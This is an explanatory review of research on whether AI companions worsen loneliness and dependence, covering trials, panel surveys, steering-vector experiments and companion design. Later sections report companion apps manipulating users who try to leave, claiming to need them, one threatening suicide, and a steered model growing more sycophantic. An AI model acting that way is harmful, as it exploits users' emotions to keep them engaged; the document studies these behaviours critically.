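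After two weeks, loneliness had fallen by about 9% among students who texted a fellow student, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. It fell by about 2% both among those who talked to the chatbot Sam and among those who kept a journal. Students sent eight to ten messages a day whether they were texting Sam or a person, so the number of messages doesn't explain the difference.

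*Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did. But students expressed far less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li thinks people may need to give support as well as receive it. If so, feeling heard might be enough to lift someone's mood for an evening but not to make them less lonely. The chatbot did reduce negative mood, which fits that idea.

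A fellow student can also do things that Sam can't, such as invite someone to a study group. A third of the students with a human partner exchanged contact details at the end. This may matter more than how good the conversation was.

The human partners had an advantage because they had met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting. Most of the students weren't very lonely, so Sam had little loneliness to relieve. With about 100 people per group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations in their final scores, so it could have missed a smaller difference between Sam and the journal in either direction. The researchers caution in the university's news release that their results don't show that chatbots make people lonelier.

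Dunn added that students have many chances to meet people, so an AI companion might be more useful to someone isolated, such as an elderly adult. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. The result is encouraging, but reported loneliness can also fall merely because someone keeps asking about it, as it did in De Freitas and colleagues' control group.

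PsyPost reports on a trial in which regular conversations with Replika reduced loneliness among students, compared with a group that had access to counselling and attended mental health events. The Replika users followed a detailed plan that included sharing their feelings regularly and completing psychological assessments. The plan may have helped them more than the companion did, and few people use Replika that way at home. In the three-week trial, where people used Replika more freely, researchers found no difference in loneliness between them and people who played word games.

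### People who choose to use it more

The 28-day ChatGPT trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab is probably the most widely cited evidence that heavy use goes with loneliness. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes its full design. The trial divided 981 participants into nine groups by mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and kind of conversation (personal, impersonal or free choice).

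The assigned conditions had no significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. If about 327 people were assigned to each of the three kinds of conversation, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations between any two. So personal conversations probably weren't much worse than impersonal ones, though they could have been slightly worse. Some press coverage gives a different impression because the first version of the paper, from March 2025, described some kinds of use as initially beneficial for loneliness.

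Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether they would have been less lonely without it. A month of ChatGPT could have made all nine groups lonelier, or less lonely, by the same amount, and comparing the groups wouldn't reveal it.

People who chose to use ChatGPT more ended the trial lonelier and more dependent on it, whatever kind of conversation the researchers had assigned them. But the heavier use may not have caused the loneliness. Suppose two women start the month equally lonely, and one loses her job in the second week. She begins talking to ChatGPT for an hour every night and finishes the month lonelier than the other woman. Adjusting for their loneliness at the start wouldn't account for the job loss, because it came later. Cathy Fang, who led the study, was wary of people concluding that more use necessarily causes harm, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI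 Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*.

Other evidence suggests that the amount of use isn't very informative by itself. Liu and colleagues surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and built a statistical model that explained about half of the differences in their loneliness. How much people used a companion did not directly predict how lonely they were, but neuroticism, social network size and problematic use were all related to loneliness.

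### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can also test whether AI makes people lonelier by taking it away from people who already use it. Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and paid them to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether participants had sent messages to ChatGPT from another device.

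The two-week group's loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more than the one-day group's. The reported p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.19, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. Trials of loneliness interventions have reduced loneliness by an average of 0.50 standard deviations. If scores on the 20-to-80 UCLA scale have a standard deviation of about 10 points, giving up AI lowered loneliness by about one point.

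The two-week group also saw more people in person and felt more supported. They did not work longer or shorter hours. In their written answers, 41.5% said their social interactions had improved, 42.3% noticed little or no change, and 8.8% described worse or mixed results. About 8% mentioned turning to other people instead of an AI, for example by asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues.

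This suggests that AI can reduce human contact even when people don't use it for company. A man who asks ChatGPT how long to roast a chicken, for example, might otherwise have called his mother and heard about her week. Only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection, so the trial is weak evidence about people who rely on AI for comfort. Without it, they might also see more of their friends, but unlike people who only ask practical questions, they would lose a source of comfort.

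Participants knew they were giving up AI, and some may have expected a break from technology to do them good. But if they had simply been answering more positively, they would probably have reported better moods too, and mood did not improve significantly. General well-being did not improve significantly either, and it also changed little in month-long UK trials of relationship-seeking AI.

Dropout could also have affected the result. About 14% of the two-week group left before the final survey, compared with 26% of the one-day group, whose members stood to earn much less. If sociable people were more likely to leave a poorly paid study, the one-day group would have looked lonelier by the end. The researchers tried to correct for dropout and got similar estimates, but such corrections account only for measured differences.

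Two other results don't fit the simple account that AI use directly makes people lonely. First, people who normally spent more time with AI each day did not benefit more from giving it up, although those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did, perhaps because they had got out of the habit of asking people for help. Second, two weeks after the break ended, the two-week group was still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the other group. Its members said they were using AI less, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no clear difference between the groups. Perhaps the break revived friendships or habits that continued once people could use AI again.

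### Following the same people for a year

Trials rarely last more than a month, but a friendship may take a year to fade. Panel studies cover longer periods by surveying the same people several times. They can also help separate the effect of loneliness on chatbot use from the effect of chatbot use on loneliness, because a cause must come before its effect.

In a simple version, researchers use each survey to predict the next one. Let $L$ be a person's loneliness and $U$ their use of chatbots for company, both measured in standard deviations from the average:

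$$L_{t+1} = pL_t + bU_t$$

$$U_{t+1} = qU_t + aL_t$$

The numbers $p$ and $q$ measure how much of a person's loneliness and chatbot use, respectively, carries over from one survey to the next. If two women are equally lonely in January but only one talks to a chatbot, $b$ is how much lonelier the chatbot user is likely to be by May. If two women use chatbots equally in January but one is lonelier, $a$ is how much more the lonelier one is likely to use them by May.

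But $b$ can be positive even if chatbots are harmless. Suppose the woman who talks to a chatbot has been lonely for most of her life, but happened to answer the January survey after a good weekend. By May she is back to her usual level, and the chatbot seems to be responsible. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing people with their own averages, to check whether a person tends to be lonelier than usual after a period of using chatbots more than usual.

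Even that can't rule out causes that change over time. A woman whose best friend gradually loses touch with her might start talking to a chatbot in spring but not fully feel the loss until autumn. Her chatbot use would come before her loneliness without causing it.

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that the four surveys were four months apart and that 979 people completed all of them. In each survey, 26 to 30% had used a chatbot for social purposes, which included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company.

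The answer depended on how Folk and Dunn measured loneliness. When they asked a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt from others, isolation predicted a later increase in chatbot use, and chatbot use predicted a later increase in isolation. On a broader scale of social connection, people who felt less connected again went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection.

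Both measures support the idea that loneliness leads people to chatbots, but only the single question supports the idea that chatbots make people lonelier. Perhaps chatbots mostly replace close confidants, in which case people could become emotionally isolated and still feel that they belong to a circle of friends. The broader measure was also more stable, so there was less change to predict. Or the single-question result could be due to chance, since the researchers describe their analyses as exploratory.

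Folk and Dunn also asked about major events such as moving home, breaking up or becoming a parent. These events were not followed by more chatbot use, so they probably don't explain why isolation and use rise together. But other things that make people lonely, such as a quarrel with a sister or the gradual onset of depression, wouldn't appear on the list.

Zhang and colleagues followed Character.AI users, who had chosen to use a companion app, for one year. They linked heavier use to less time with people in person, and less time with people to lower well-being. Multiplying the two estimates (−0.17 and about 0.14) implies that one standard deviation more use goes with about 0.02 standard deviations lower well-being through lost contact. This link is very weak, and only one of the six well-being questions was about loneliness.

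The researchers measured use and contact in the same survey, so having less contact could also lead people to use chatbots more. Someone whose friends have moved away, for example, may fill the free evenings with Character.AI. Dropout is a less serious problem than it looks, because nearly all the people who didn't return had left the recruitment website. Still, those who did return had been less happy at the start and had used chatbots less intensively than those who didn't.

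Zhang and colleagues point out a harm that studies of users would miss. If a man stays in with an AI companion instead of meeting his brother, his brother also spends the evening without him. Widespread use of companions could therefore make even people who have never tried one lonelier, and comparing users with non-users would not detect this.

### Replika users on Reddit

For *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yunhao Yuan and colleagues at Aalto University identified companion users on Reddit by looking for posts that mentioned "my Replika" or "my Rep". They compared what these people wrote in the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika community.

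To estimate what would have happened without Replika, the researchers used three comparison groups: people who posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who posted about neither. They used a statistical model to estimate how likely each person was to be a Replika user, based on earlier posting habits and language. They then compared people with similar likelihoods, which left 1,984 Replika users and about 5,600 to 6,800 people in each comparison group.

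Next, they compared how much each group had changed, a method known as difference-in-differences. Suppose signs of loneliness rise from 3% to 4% of posts among Replika users and from 3% to 3.5% among similar people. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, half a percentage point. The method removes any difference between the groups that stays the same over time.

The actual estimates were about that size. Signs of loneliness rose by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points relative to the comparison groups, and signs of suicidal thoughts by 0.6 to 1.4 points. The posts were classified by software trained on communities such as one for lonely people, which was about 90% accurate in tests. Signs of depression also became relatively more common, but so did talk about other people and relationships.

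The loneliness gap seems to have opened mainly because the other groups improved. The paper reports an average change of 0.03 among Replika users and of between −0.30 and −0.47 in the comparison groups. Replika may have kept its users from recovering as others did, but the matching could produce the same pattern even if Replika had no effect. Suppose a ChatGPT enthusiast who is rarely lonely gets divorced and writes about it for a year. The model matches him with a Replika user who is lonely most years. A year later he feels better and the Replika user feels the same, which makes Replika look harmful. The researchers checked that the groups had followed similar trends beforehand, but this doesn't fully remove the problem.

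Posting in a Replika community may also change what people write about. Someone explaining why they wanted a companion will probably mention loneliness, unlike someone asking why Alexa won't play a song. And people don't necessarily start posting when they start using the app, since a lonely spell might prompt a long-standing user to look for other users to talk to.

Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, said in Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* that a companion's unfailing support makes human relationships seem more demanding, and that people stop reaching out. Some of the team's 18 interviewees described withdrawing from others, but the team can't tell from Reddit posts whether anyone called their friends less. The researchers also say their findings don't settle whether relying on AI for emotional support is good or bad for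 people.

### When loneliness and use feed each other

Loneliness and chatbot use can keep increasing each other without limit only if the effect of loneliness on use, multiplied by the effect of use on loneliness, is at least 1. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a man moves to a new city and his loneliness rises by 5 points on the 20-to-80 UCLA scale. Each extra point leads him to use an AI companion for 2 more minutes a day ($a = 2$). The table shows what happens if each extra minute adds 0.1 or 0.6 points of loneliness.

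| | Loneliness added if $b = 0.1$ ($a \times b = 0.2$) | Loneliness added if $b = 0.6$ ($a \times b = 1.2$) |
|---|---|---|
| The move itself | 5 | 5 |
| First round | 1 | 6 |
| Second round | 0.2 | 7.2 |
| Third round | 0.04 | 8.6 |
| Total so far | 6.2 | 26.8 |

In the first case, the man's loneliness settles at 6.25 points above where it started. In the second, each round adds more than the last. The increase must eventually stop, because the scale ends at 80 and a day has only 24 hours, but he could become very lonely before then.

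The tipping point is lower in a panel study, because loneliness and habits persist. If people keep 60% of their loneliness and 60% of their chatbot use from one survey to the next, an increase in either goes on having effects at later surveys, and those effects add up to 2.5 times the first one. The tipping point for $a \times b$ then falls from 1 to 0.16, or in general to

$$(1 - p)(1 - q)$$

An effect of 0.4 standard deviations in each direction from one survey to the next would be enough to reach it. Effects that look moderate in a table of results could be dangerous if both loneliness and use are persistent.

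The effects researchers have found appear to be weaker than that. Folk told 404 Media that both effects in the panel study were small and of similar size, and he cautioned against calling the pattern a spiral. If both were 0.1 (another invented figure), a passing rise in loneliness would shrink to 23% of its original size after three more surveys, compared with 22% if chatbots had no effect. A loop that weak would slow people's recovery slightly but wouldn't drive them into isolation. On average, people in the study also didn't use chatbots for company more often as the year went on, which they probably would have done if many of them had been caught in a spiral.

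### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers compared AI with.

| Study | Comparison | Length | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréget and colleagues | Daily AI conversations or life as usual | 4 weeks | Higher with AI |
| Li and colleagues | A chatbot or a journal | 2 weeks | No difference |
| Li and colleagues | Texting a student or a journal | 2 weeks | Lower with a student |
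| Three-week Replika trial | Replika or word games | 3 weeks | No difference |
| Fang and colleagues | Nine ways of using ChatGPT | 4 weeks | No difference |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks without AI or one day | 2 weeks | Lower without AI |
| Folk and Dunn | More use or less use, by choice | 12 months | Higher with more use on one measure of two |

Li and colleagues' chatbot seems harmless compared with keeping a journal, but a poor choice compared with talking to another student. The right comparison depends on what a person would otherwise do.

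The trials' results also conflict less than the table suggests, because the small trials were unlikely to detect small effects. If regular use raises loneliness by 0.1 standard deviations, about the size of the change that Zhao and colleagues found when people stopped, a trial the size of the Replika one would detect that only about one time in ten. That trial assigned 183 people to two groups. The comparison between Sam and the journal would have been only slightly more likely to detect the effect. The French trial had thousands of people per group and would almost certainly have detected it. A small harmful effect is therefore compatible with every result in the table.

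Short trials could miss the worst effects, because people who feel better after a chat may feel worse after a month, and friends may keep inviting someone for a while before they give up. Short trials could also exaggerate the harm if people need a few months to learn how much AI use suits them. Panel surveys cover a longer period, but with four months between surveys they can't detect effects that come and go within a week.

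The hardest difference to resolve is between use that researchers assign and use that people choose. Trials give participants a modest amount of AI use, often a few minutes a day, and many of them would never have sought it out. Surveys include people who spend whole evenings with a companion, but those people may already be lonelier or going through a bad time. Trials could therefore underestimate the harm to heavy users, while surveys could overestimate it.

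Researchers could ask people who already spend three hours a night with a companion to stop for a few weeks, as Zhao and colleagues did with users of ChatGPT. They could hardly ask people to take up that much use for a year. People who volunteered to stop would probably be less attached to their companions than most heavy users are. The researchers would also need to offer other support, since a few participants might have nobody else to talk to.

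## Which design choices raise or lower dependence?

People become more attached to a chatbot that behaves as if it wants a relationship, but after a month they are no better off than people who used a more impersonal one. This is the clearest result so far on how design affects dependence. Talking about feelings also increases attachment, while giving the chatbot a memory has made less difference than users' reports suggest. Some companion apps pressure users to stay when they say goodbye. This keeps people talking a little longer, but the experiments were too short to show whether it makes them dependent. Most designs meant to reduce dependence have not been tested.

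### A dial for relationship-seeking

Kirk and colleagues wanted to vary how much a chatbot seeks a bond while changing as little else as possible. They used a steering vector, which acts on the model's internal calculations, because a participant could counter written instructions by asking the chatbot to behave differently.

A language model turns a message into long lists of numbers and transforms them, layer by layer, before it produces the next word. A steering vector is one more list of the same length, which researchers add at a chosen layer. If $h$ is the list the model has computed at that layer and $v$ is the steering vector, the next layer receives

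$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much of $v$ is added or subtracted. To find $v$, the team assembled about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding reply to the same message. They adjusted $v$ until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely. They left the rest of the model, Llama-3.1-70B, unchanged. If a user mentions a bad day at work, the model might say at $\lambda = 1$ that it has been thinking about her and has had days like that too. At $\lambda = -1$, it might list some ways to reduce stress.

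The steered model's manner was hard for simulated users to change. When they asked for a different manner, the steered model shifted by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while models that relied on written instructions shifted by about 4 points.

However, raising $\lambda$ also made the model agree with people more. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9% at $\lambda = -1.5$ to 88.6% at $\lambda = 1.5$, though the trials used a slightly narrower range of $\lambda$. Some of the effects that follow may therefore come from the model's agreement rather than its apparent wish for a bond. This distinction matters to developers because they might be able to keep the warmth and remove the sycophancy.

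### A month with five versions of one chatbot

In the main trial, Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five settings between −1 and 1. They also randomized whether participants discussed personal and emotional subjects or debated UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Participants talked to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and about 90% stayed to the end. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

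The table compares the two relationship-seeking settings with the two relationship-avoiding ones in the month-long trial. All the ratings run from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Difference with relationship-seeking AI (points) |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
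| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| How conscious AI assistants seem | +11.0 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious and has feelings | +4.9 |

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at the moderate setting of 0.5, and people liked the most effusive version less. The researchers tested only five settings, so the true peak could be at a somewhat higher or lower one. They estimated that the median model released in 2025 behaved like their chatbot at 0.28, a little below the peak. A company that made such a model slightly warmer would probably see both better ratings and more attached users, so it wouldn't learn of any problem from the ratings.

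The appeal of the relationship-seeking versions also faded. In the first conversation, people found them 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding versions, but by the twentieth the lead had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per conversation, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by 0.19 points, so each accounted for about half of the change.

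Attachment did not fade in the same way. The researchers measured the sadness in the table, which they call separation distress, every Friday with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Relationship-seeking AI raised it by 6.04 points on average. Distress grew by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking ones. Most of the growth came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot for good, so it may reflect their reaction to the ending more than a steady growth in attachment over the month.

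To test behaviour, the team told participants at the end that the servers would shut down, and let them say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay. Even so, 44% said goodbye, with odds about twice as high as after a single session. But people who had used relationship-seeking versions were no more likely to do so overall, partly because many users of the coldest version also said goodbye. This behaviour is weaker evidence than the questionnaires that relationship-seeking creates attachment.

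Making a chatbot more relationship-seeking had little or no effect on psychosocial health. Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires into one score for emotional health, mostly depression, anxiety and general well-being, and another for social health, which covers loneliness and contact with other people. Relationship-seeking changed the emotional score by 0.00 standard deviations and the social score by 0.04, and the confidence intervals rule out a benefit of more than about 0.1 on either. This gives little support to the view that a warm companion relieves loneliness, or to the view that it makes loneliness worse. But everyone in the comparison talked to a chatbot, so the result is about the effect of the chatbot's manner and can't show that daily use is harmless.

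In the largest study of chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism, lonely people were barely more inclined than others to see minds in gadgets, if at all. In the trial of relationship-seeking chatbots, people randomly assigned to use one came to believe somewhat more strongly that AI in general has feelings, though most still thought it was not conscious. A single session had no detectable effect on that belief a month later. Whether users see a mind in a chatbot may therefore depend more on how a company designs it than on how lonely they are. The trial doesn't show whether this belief made people more attached, because making the chatbot more relationship-seeking increased both.

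### Wanting without liking

Psychologists distinguish liking something, which means enjoying it, from wanting it, which means feeling driven to seek it out. The two usually go together, but in some addictions the wanting continues without the liking, as when a gambler no longer enjoys slot machines but still feels driven to play them. Kirk and colleagues think a milder version of this may happen with relationship-seeking AI, since its appeal fell while users' separation distress rose.

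Averages can mislead here, because the people who felt sadder might not be the ones who had grown bored. The researchers therefore estimated each person's trend in how likeable and engaging they found the chatbot, and their trend in how sad they felt at the end of each week.

| | Sadness rising | Sadness falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rising** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking falling** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

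The 23% whose liking fell while their sadness rose are the ones the researchers describe as showing signals of dependency. To compare how common this pattern was under different conditions, they used the number needed to harm, a measure from epidemiology:

$$\text{NNH} = \frac{1}{\text{risk if exposed} - \text{risk if not exposed}}$$

The published figures imply that about 25% of people who used a relationship-seeking AI showed the pattern, compared with about 21% of those who used a relationship-avoiding one. That is about one additional person for every 23 who used the relationship-seeking version.

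Emotional conversation also added one case per 23 people compared with political debate. Users typically get both emotional conversation and a warm, relationship-seeking companion. If the two effects simply add up, together they would add two cases per 23 people, or one per 11.5. The trial found one per 11, so there is no sign that warmth and emotional conversation make each other's effects worse.

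These numbers are easy to overread because the classification depends only on the direction of each trend. A person whose sadness rose from 20 to 22 while their liking fell from 80 to 79 counts as much as someone who finds it very hard to log off. About one in five people who used a relationship-avoiding chatbot also showed the pattern, and it seems unlikely that so many were becoming dependent on it. The tests were also one-sided, so they looked only for an increase. The result for relationship-seeking alone (p = 0.025) would be borderline in an ordinary two-sided test, while the result for the combination (p = 0.002) is more secure.

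### Memory and emotional topics

In the month-long trial, memory didn't make a chatbot more likeable, engaging or helpful, even though a companion that remembers to ask about a job interview seems caring and so easier to get attached to. Half of the participants had a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier conversations, and they noticed the difference, rating its memory at 83.6 out of 100 compared with 33.0 in the other group. Memory had no effect on emotional or social health, but it did make people see the chatbot as slightly more like a friend (3.0 points) and AI as more conscious (4.5 points).

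Kirk and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's relationship-seeking manner can give users the illusion of being known. Even among people whose chatbot remembered nothing, the relationship-seeking versions scored 13.2 points higher for seeming to remember.

Long-term users describe memory as much more important. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI when they were about 18 to 25. One said her companion became more endearing as it learned about her, until it was "more than a tool". Another took it as a sign of real care when hers mentioned a small detail from days before. Four weeks of ten-minute chats may be too short for a shared history to matter, or people may credit memory for closeness that has other causes.

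A companion with a bad memory can also create work for its user. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companions, quotes a user who kept reminding a character of things it kept forgetting, and describes this as emotional labour. People often value what they have worked to maintain, so forgetfulness may protect users from dependence less than expected.

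The subject of conversation affected reliance more clearly than memory did. In the month-long trial, people who discussed emotional and personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than people who debated policy. Reliance here meant wanting to take problems to the chatbot between sessions and acting on its advice. The gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. People in the emotional and personal group were also more willing to confide in the chatbot and more inclined to seek AI companionship later. Yet they found it less helpful, and their emotional health ended up 0.06 standard deviations worse.

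The worse emotional health of people who talked about their feelings may reflect a missed benefit more than direct harm. After a month, their emotional health was about the same as that of people in the single-session trial, while those who debated politics had better emotional health. This comparison is weaker than the others because assignment to the two trials wasn't random. It also wouldn't make sense to advise someone who is grieving to discuss politics instead. Developers can't choose what users bring up, but they do decide whether a chatbot asked to fix a spreadsheet also asks how the user is feeling.

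### Voice, appearance and a choice of style

An engaging voice did not significantly change loneliness or emotional dependence in the 28-day ChatGPT trial. A visible body might have more effect. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes two experiments by Shaphali Gupta, Sumit Saxena and Sonia Kataria. In the first, 167 students read about talking to either an emotionally intelligent or a robotic chatbot. Those who imagined the emotionally intelligent one reported better psychological well-being but less interest in socialising with people, and feeling close to the chatbot accounted for both differences.

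The second experiment, with 350 students, added augmented reality, which places a digital figure in the user's surroundings through a phone camera. Students watched a demonstration and imagined the chatbot sitting beside them, which strengthened both effects. But the students were predicting how a companion would affect them, and such predictions can be wrong. In De Freitas and colleagues' 15-minute experiment, participants underestimated how much relief a chatbot would bring.

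Some of the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed did respond to lifelike images. One chose Nomi over Replika for its realistic photographs. Another tried to leave the app Kindroid but went back, partly because its characters could wave and move their mouths when they spoke.

Companies have also begun to let users choose a chatbot's manner, such as warm and friendly or professional and robotic. Kirk and colleagues discuss this as a way to give people more control, but didn't test it. Their results suggest a problem, because people would presumably choose based on their first few conversations, when a relationship-seeking manner appeals most, and might settle on the moderately warm setting that produced the most attachment. When Ibrahim and colleagues offered sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, more people chose the sycophantic one than a neutral or challenging one. An app could ask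 again after a month, when users know how the warm version feels and whether it has helped them.

Validation may be the feature that matters most to users who feel dependent. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of how young adults perceive AI dependence, compared groups' answers about 15 aspects of chatbot design. The only significant difference was in answers about how the chatbot validates or supports the user's thoughts and feelings. This result is worth following up but is weak evidence, because with 15 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold and no correction, chance alone would produce at least one such result about 54% of the time if the tests were independent.

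### When users try to leave

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app, which gives it a chance to respond. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 12 to 23% of conversations in three datasets, and in more than half of some of the longest conversations. They then had GPT-4o pose as a user of six companion apps and say goodbye after four exchanges. They collected and classified 200 replies from each app.

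Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Some of these apps host characters that users wrote, so the companies may not have planned every manipulative reply. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from training, developers' instructions or something else.

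None of the 200 replies from the sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for well-being, were manipulative, which shows that users can leave an app without being manipulated into staying. De Freitas advises the company behind Flourish and holds shares in it, according to a disclosure in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Someone else could check the result fairly easily.

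In an experiment testing whether the tactics work, 1,161 adults chatted with an AI for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The AI answered with an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative messages, and people could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to a goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
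|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | – | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 15.5% | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Grabs or restrains the user, in words | 13.4% | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Demands an answer | 19.8% | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Says it needs the user | 21.1% | 0.93 | 70.0 |

The paper's headline figure, an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, sounds more alarming than it is because most people sent nothing after an ordinary farewell, so almost any reply would be a large multiple. In the most effective condition, the chatbot said it wanted to say one more thing, which people could hardly learn without replying. They stayed about 82 seconds longer than after an ordinary farewell.

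Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger helped explain why people replied to all five messages. Enjoyment and guilt did not explain why people stayed. In about three quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers examined, people repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. One person, whose chatbot had claimed to fear being alone, told it to take care of itself.

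The hint worked as well after a 5-minute chat as after a 15-minute one, so it doesn't seem to need an established bond. People also minded it least of the tactics, and it made them no more inclined to quit the app than an ordinary farewell did, while pleading and restraint made them much more inclined to. Companies therefore can't rely on customers' complaints to identify the tactics that keep people talking after they meant to leave. Harvard D3 adds that people respond less to curiosity when they perceive an intent to manipulate, so learning to recognise the tactic might offer some protection.

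An extra minute and a half of chat is far from emotional dependence. It might matter more if it happened every night, since the user would repeatedly stay longer than they intended. But people might also learn to ignore the hints, as they do with advertisements.

### Companions that claim to need their users

Pleas for company kept people talking the least. But De Freitas has predicted that guilt should work better on people who are already attached, and participants in these experiments had used the chatbot for at most 15 minutes. Chen and Hiniker's interviews give some idea of what happens over a longer time. Thirteen of their 16 participants also shared excerpts from their chats.

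De Freitas suggests that companions can engage people's urge to look after others. Two exchanges fit this idea, with users comforting their companions instead of being comforted. One woman's companion asked her every morning whether she truly loved him or was only using him. She kept swearing that she loved him, and he kept doubting it. She came to think that he needed company more than she did, because he could feel alive only while they were talking. In the other exchange, a man told his companion that he was tired of studying, and it said it was worried that he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He set his tiredness aside and asked what was wrong.

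Other companions claimed to be irreplaceable. When one woman's parents objected to her going to a concert, her companion said they might not understand what the concert meant to her, and that he would always be on her side. Participants said such conversations made them rely more on their companions. Another woman's companion encouraged her to go out and meet people, but added that she would always have it to come back to. Because a companion can encourage a user to turn both to other people and to the app in a single sentence, it is hard to judge one from isolated replies.

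The most extreme case was a Character.AI companion that threatened suicide when its user tried to end the relationship. She found this frightening even though she knew the character wasn't real. Another user had based the companion on a character in a novel who had a mental illness, so the threat may have come from the model portraying that character too faithfully. It was still unsafe, because someone less able to keep the fiction in mind might have stayed in the relationship.

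One participant's companion would block her after an argument, and she would use up her free messages winning him back, then have to pay. Chen and Hiniker call such features relationship-based deceptive patterns, meaning designs that benefit the product by exploiting people's impulse to build and maintain relationships. The study had 16 participants, some of whom had posted publicly about their relationships, so it can't show how common these patterns are. Some participants were dating ChatGPT, and several of the patterns occurred there as well as in dedicated companion apps.

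### Telling reliance from harm in a conversation

A companion would have to detect that someone had become too dependent before it could adjust its behaviour in response. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to list what it should look for in *From Reliance to Overreliance*. Their taxonomy separates 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance, such as deferring to the AI on emotional questions, from 35 kinds of harm, such as distress or a damaged relationship. They applied it to 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding histories that consisted only of role-play.

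At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the histories, and at least one harm in 10.5%. The two most common behaviours were talking about one's private life and treating the AI as a genuine companion. People do both with any friend, and sceptics would call them fondness, so the 63.2% figure doesn't mean that most users were overreliant. Clearer signs were rare. Five histories included a statement that the user didn't need to talk to others, and one showed the user compulsively returning to the app. The messages that showed any of the behaviours were concentrated in a few histories, with five containing 61% of them.

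Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether open-source language models could detect the behaviours, and found at least one satisfactory method for 12 of the 14. Every method missed the two just mentioned, having no need for other people and returning compulsively. A safety system would probably most need to catch these two, but the test included only five examples of one and a single example of the other, so poor results were likely. The researchers recommend graduated responses to patterns that recur and combine, rather than an alarm at a single message. A user who says "you're the only one who gets me" once after a bad date probably needs no intervention. If she says it every night for a month and stops mentioning friends, a companion might start asking about them.

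### Designs meant to reduce dependence

The best-tested way to reduce attachment is to make the chatbot act less as if it wants a relationship. In the month-long trial, this lowered separation distress without reducing the chatbot's helpfulness or users' health, and people liked these versions more as time went on. Apps can also simply say goodbye back when a user says goodbye. In the experiment, most people who got this reply left immediately.

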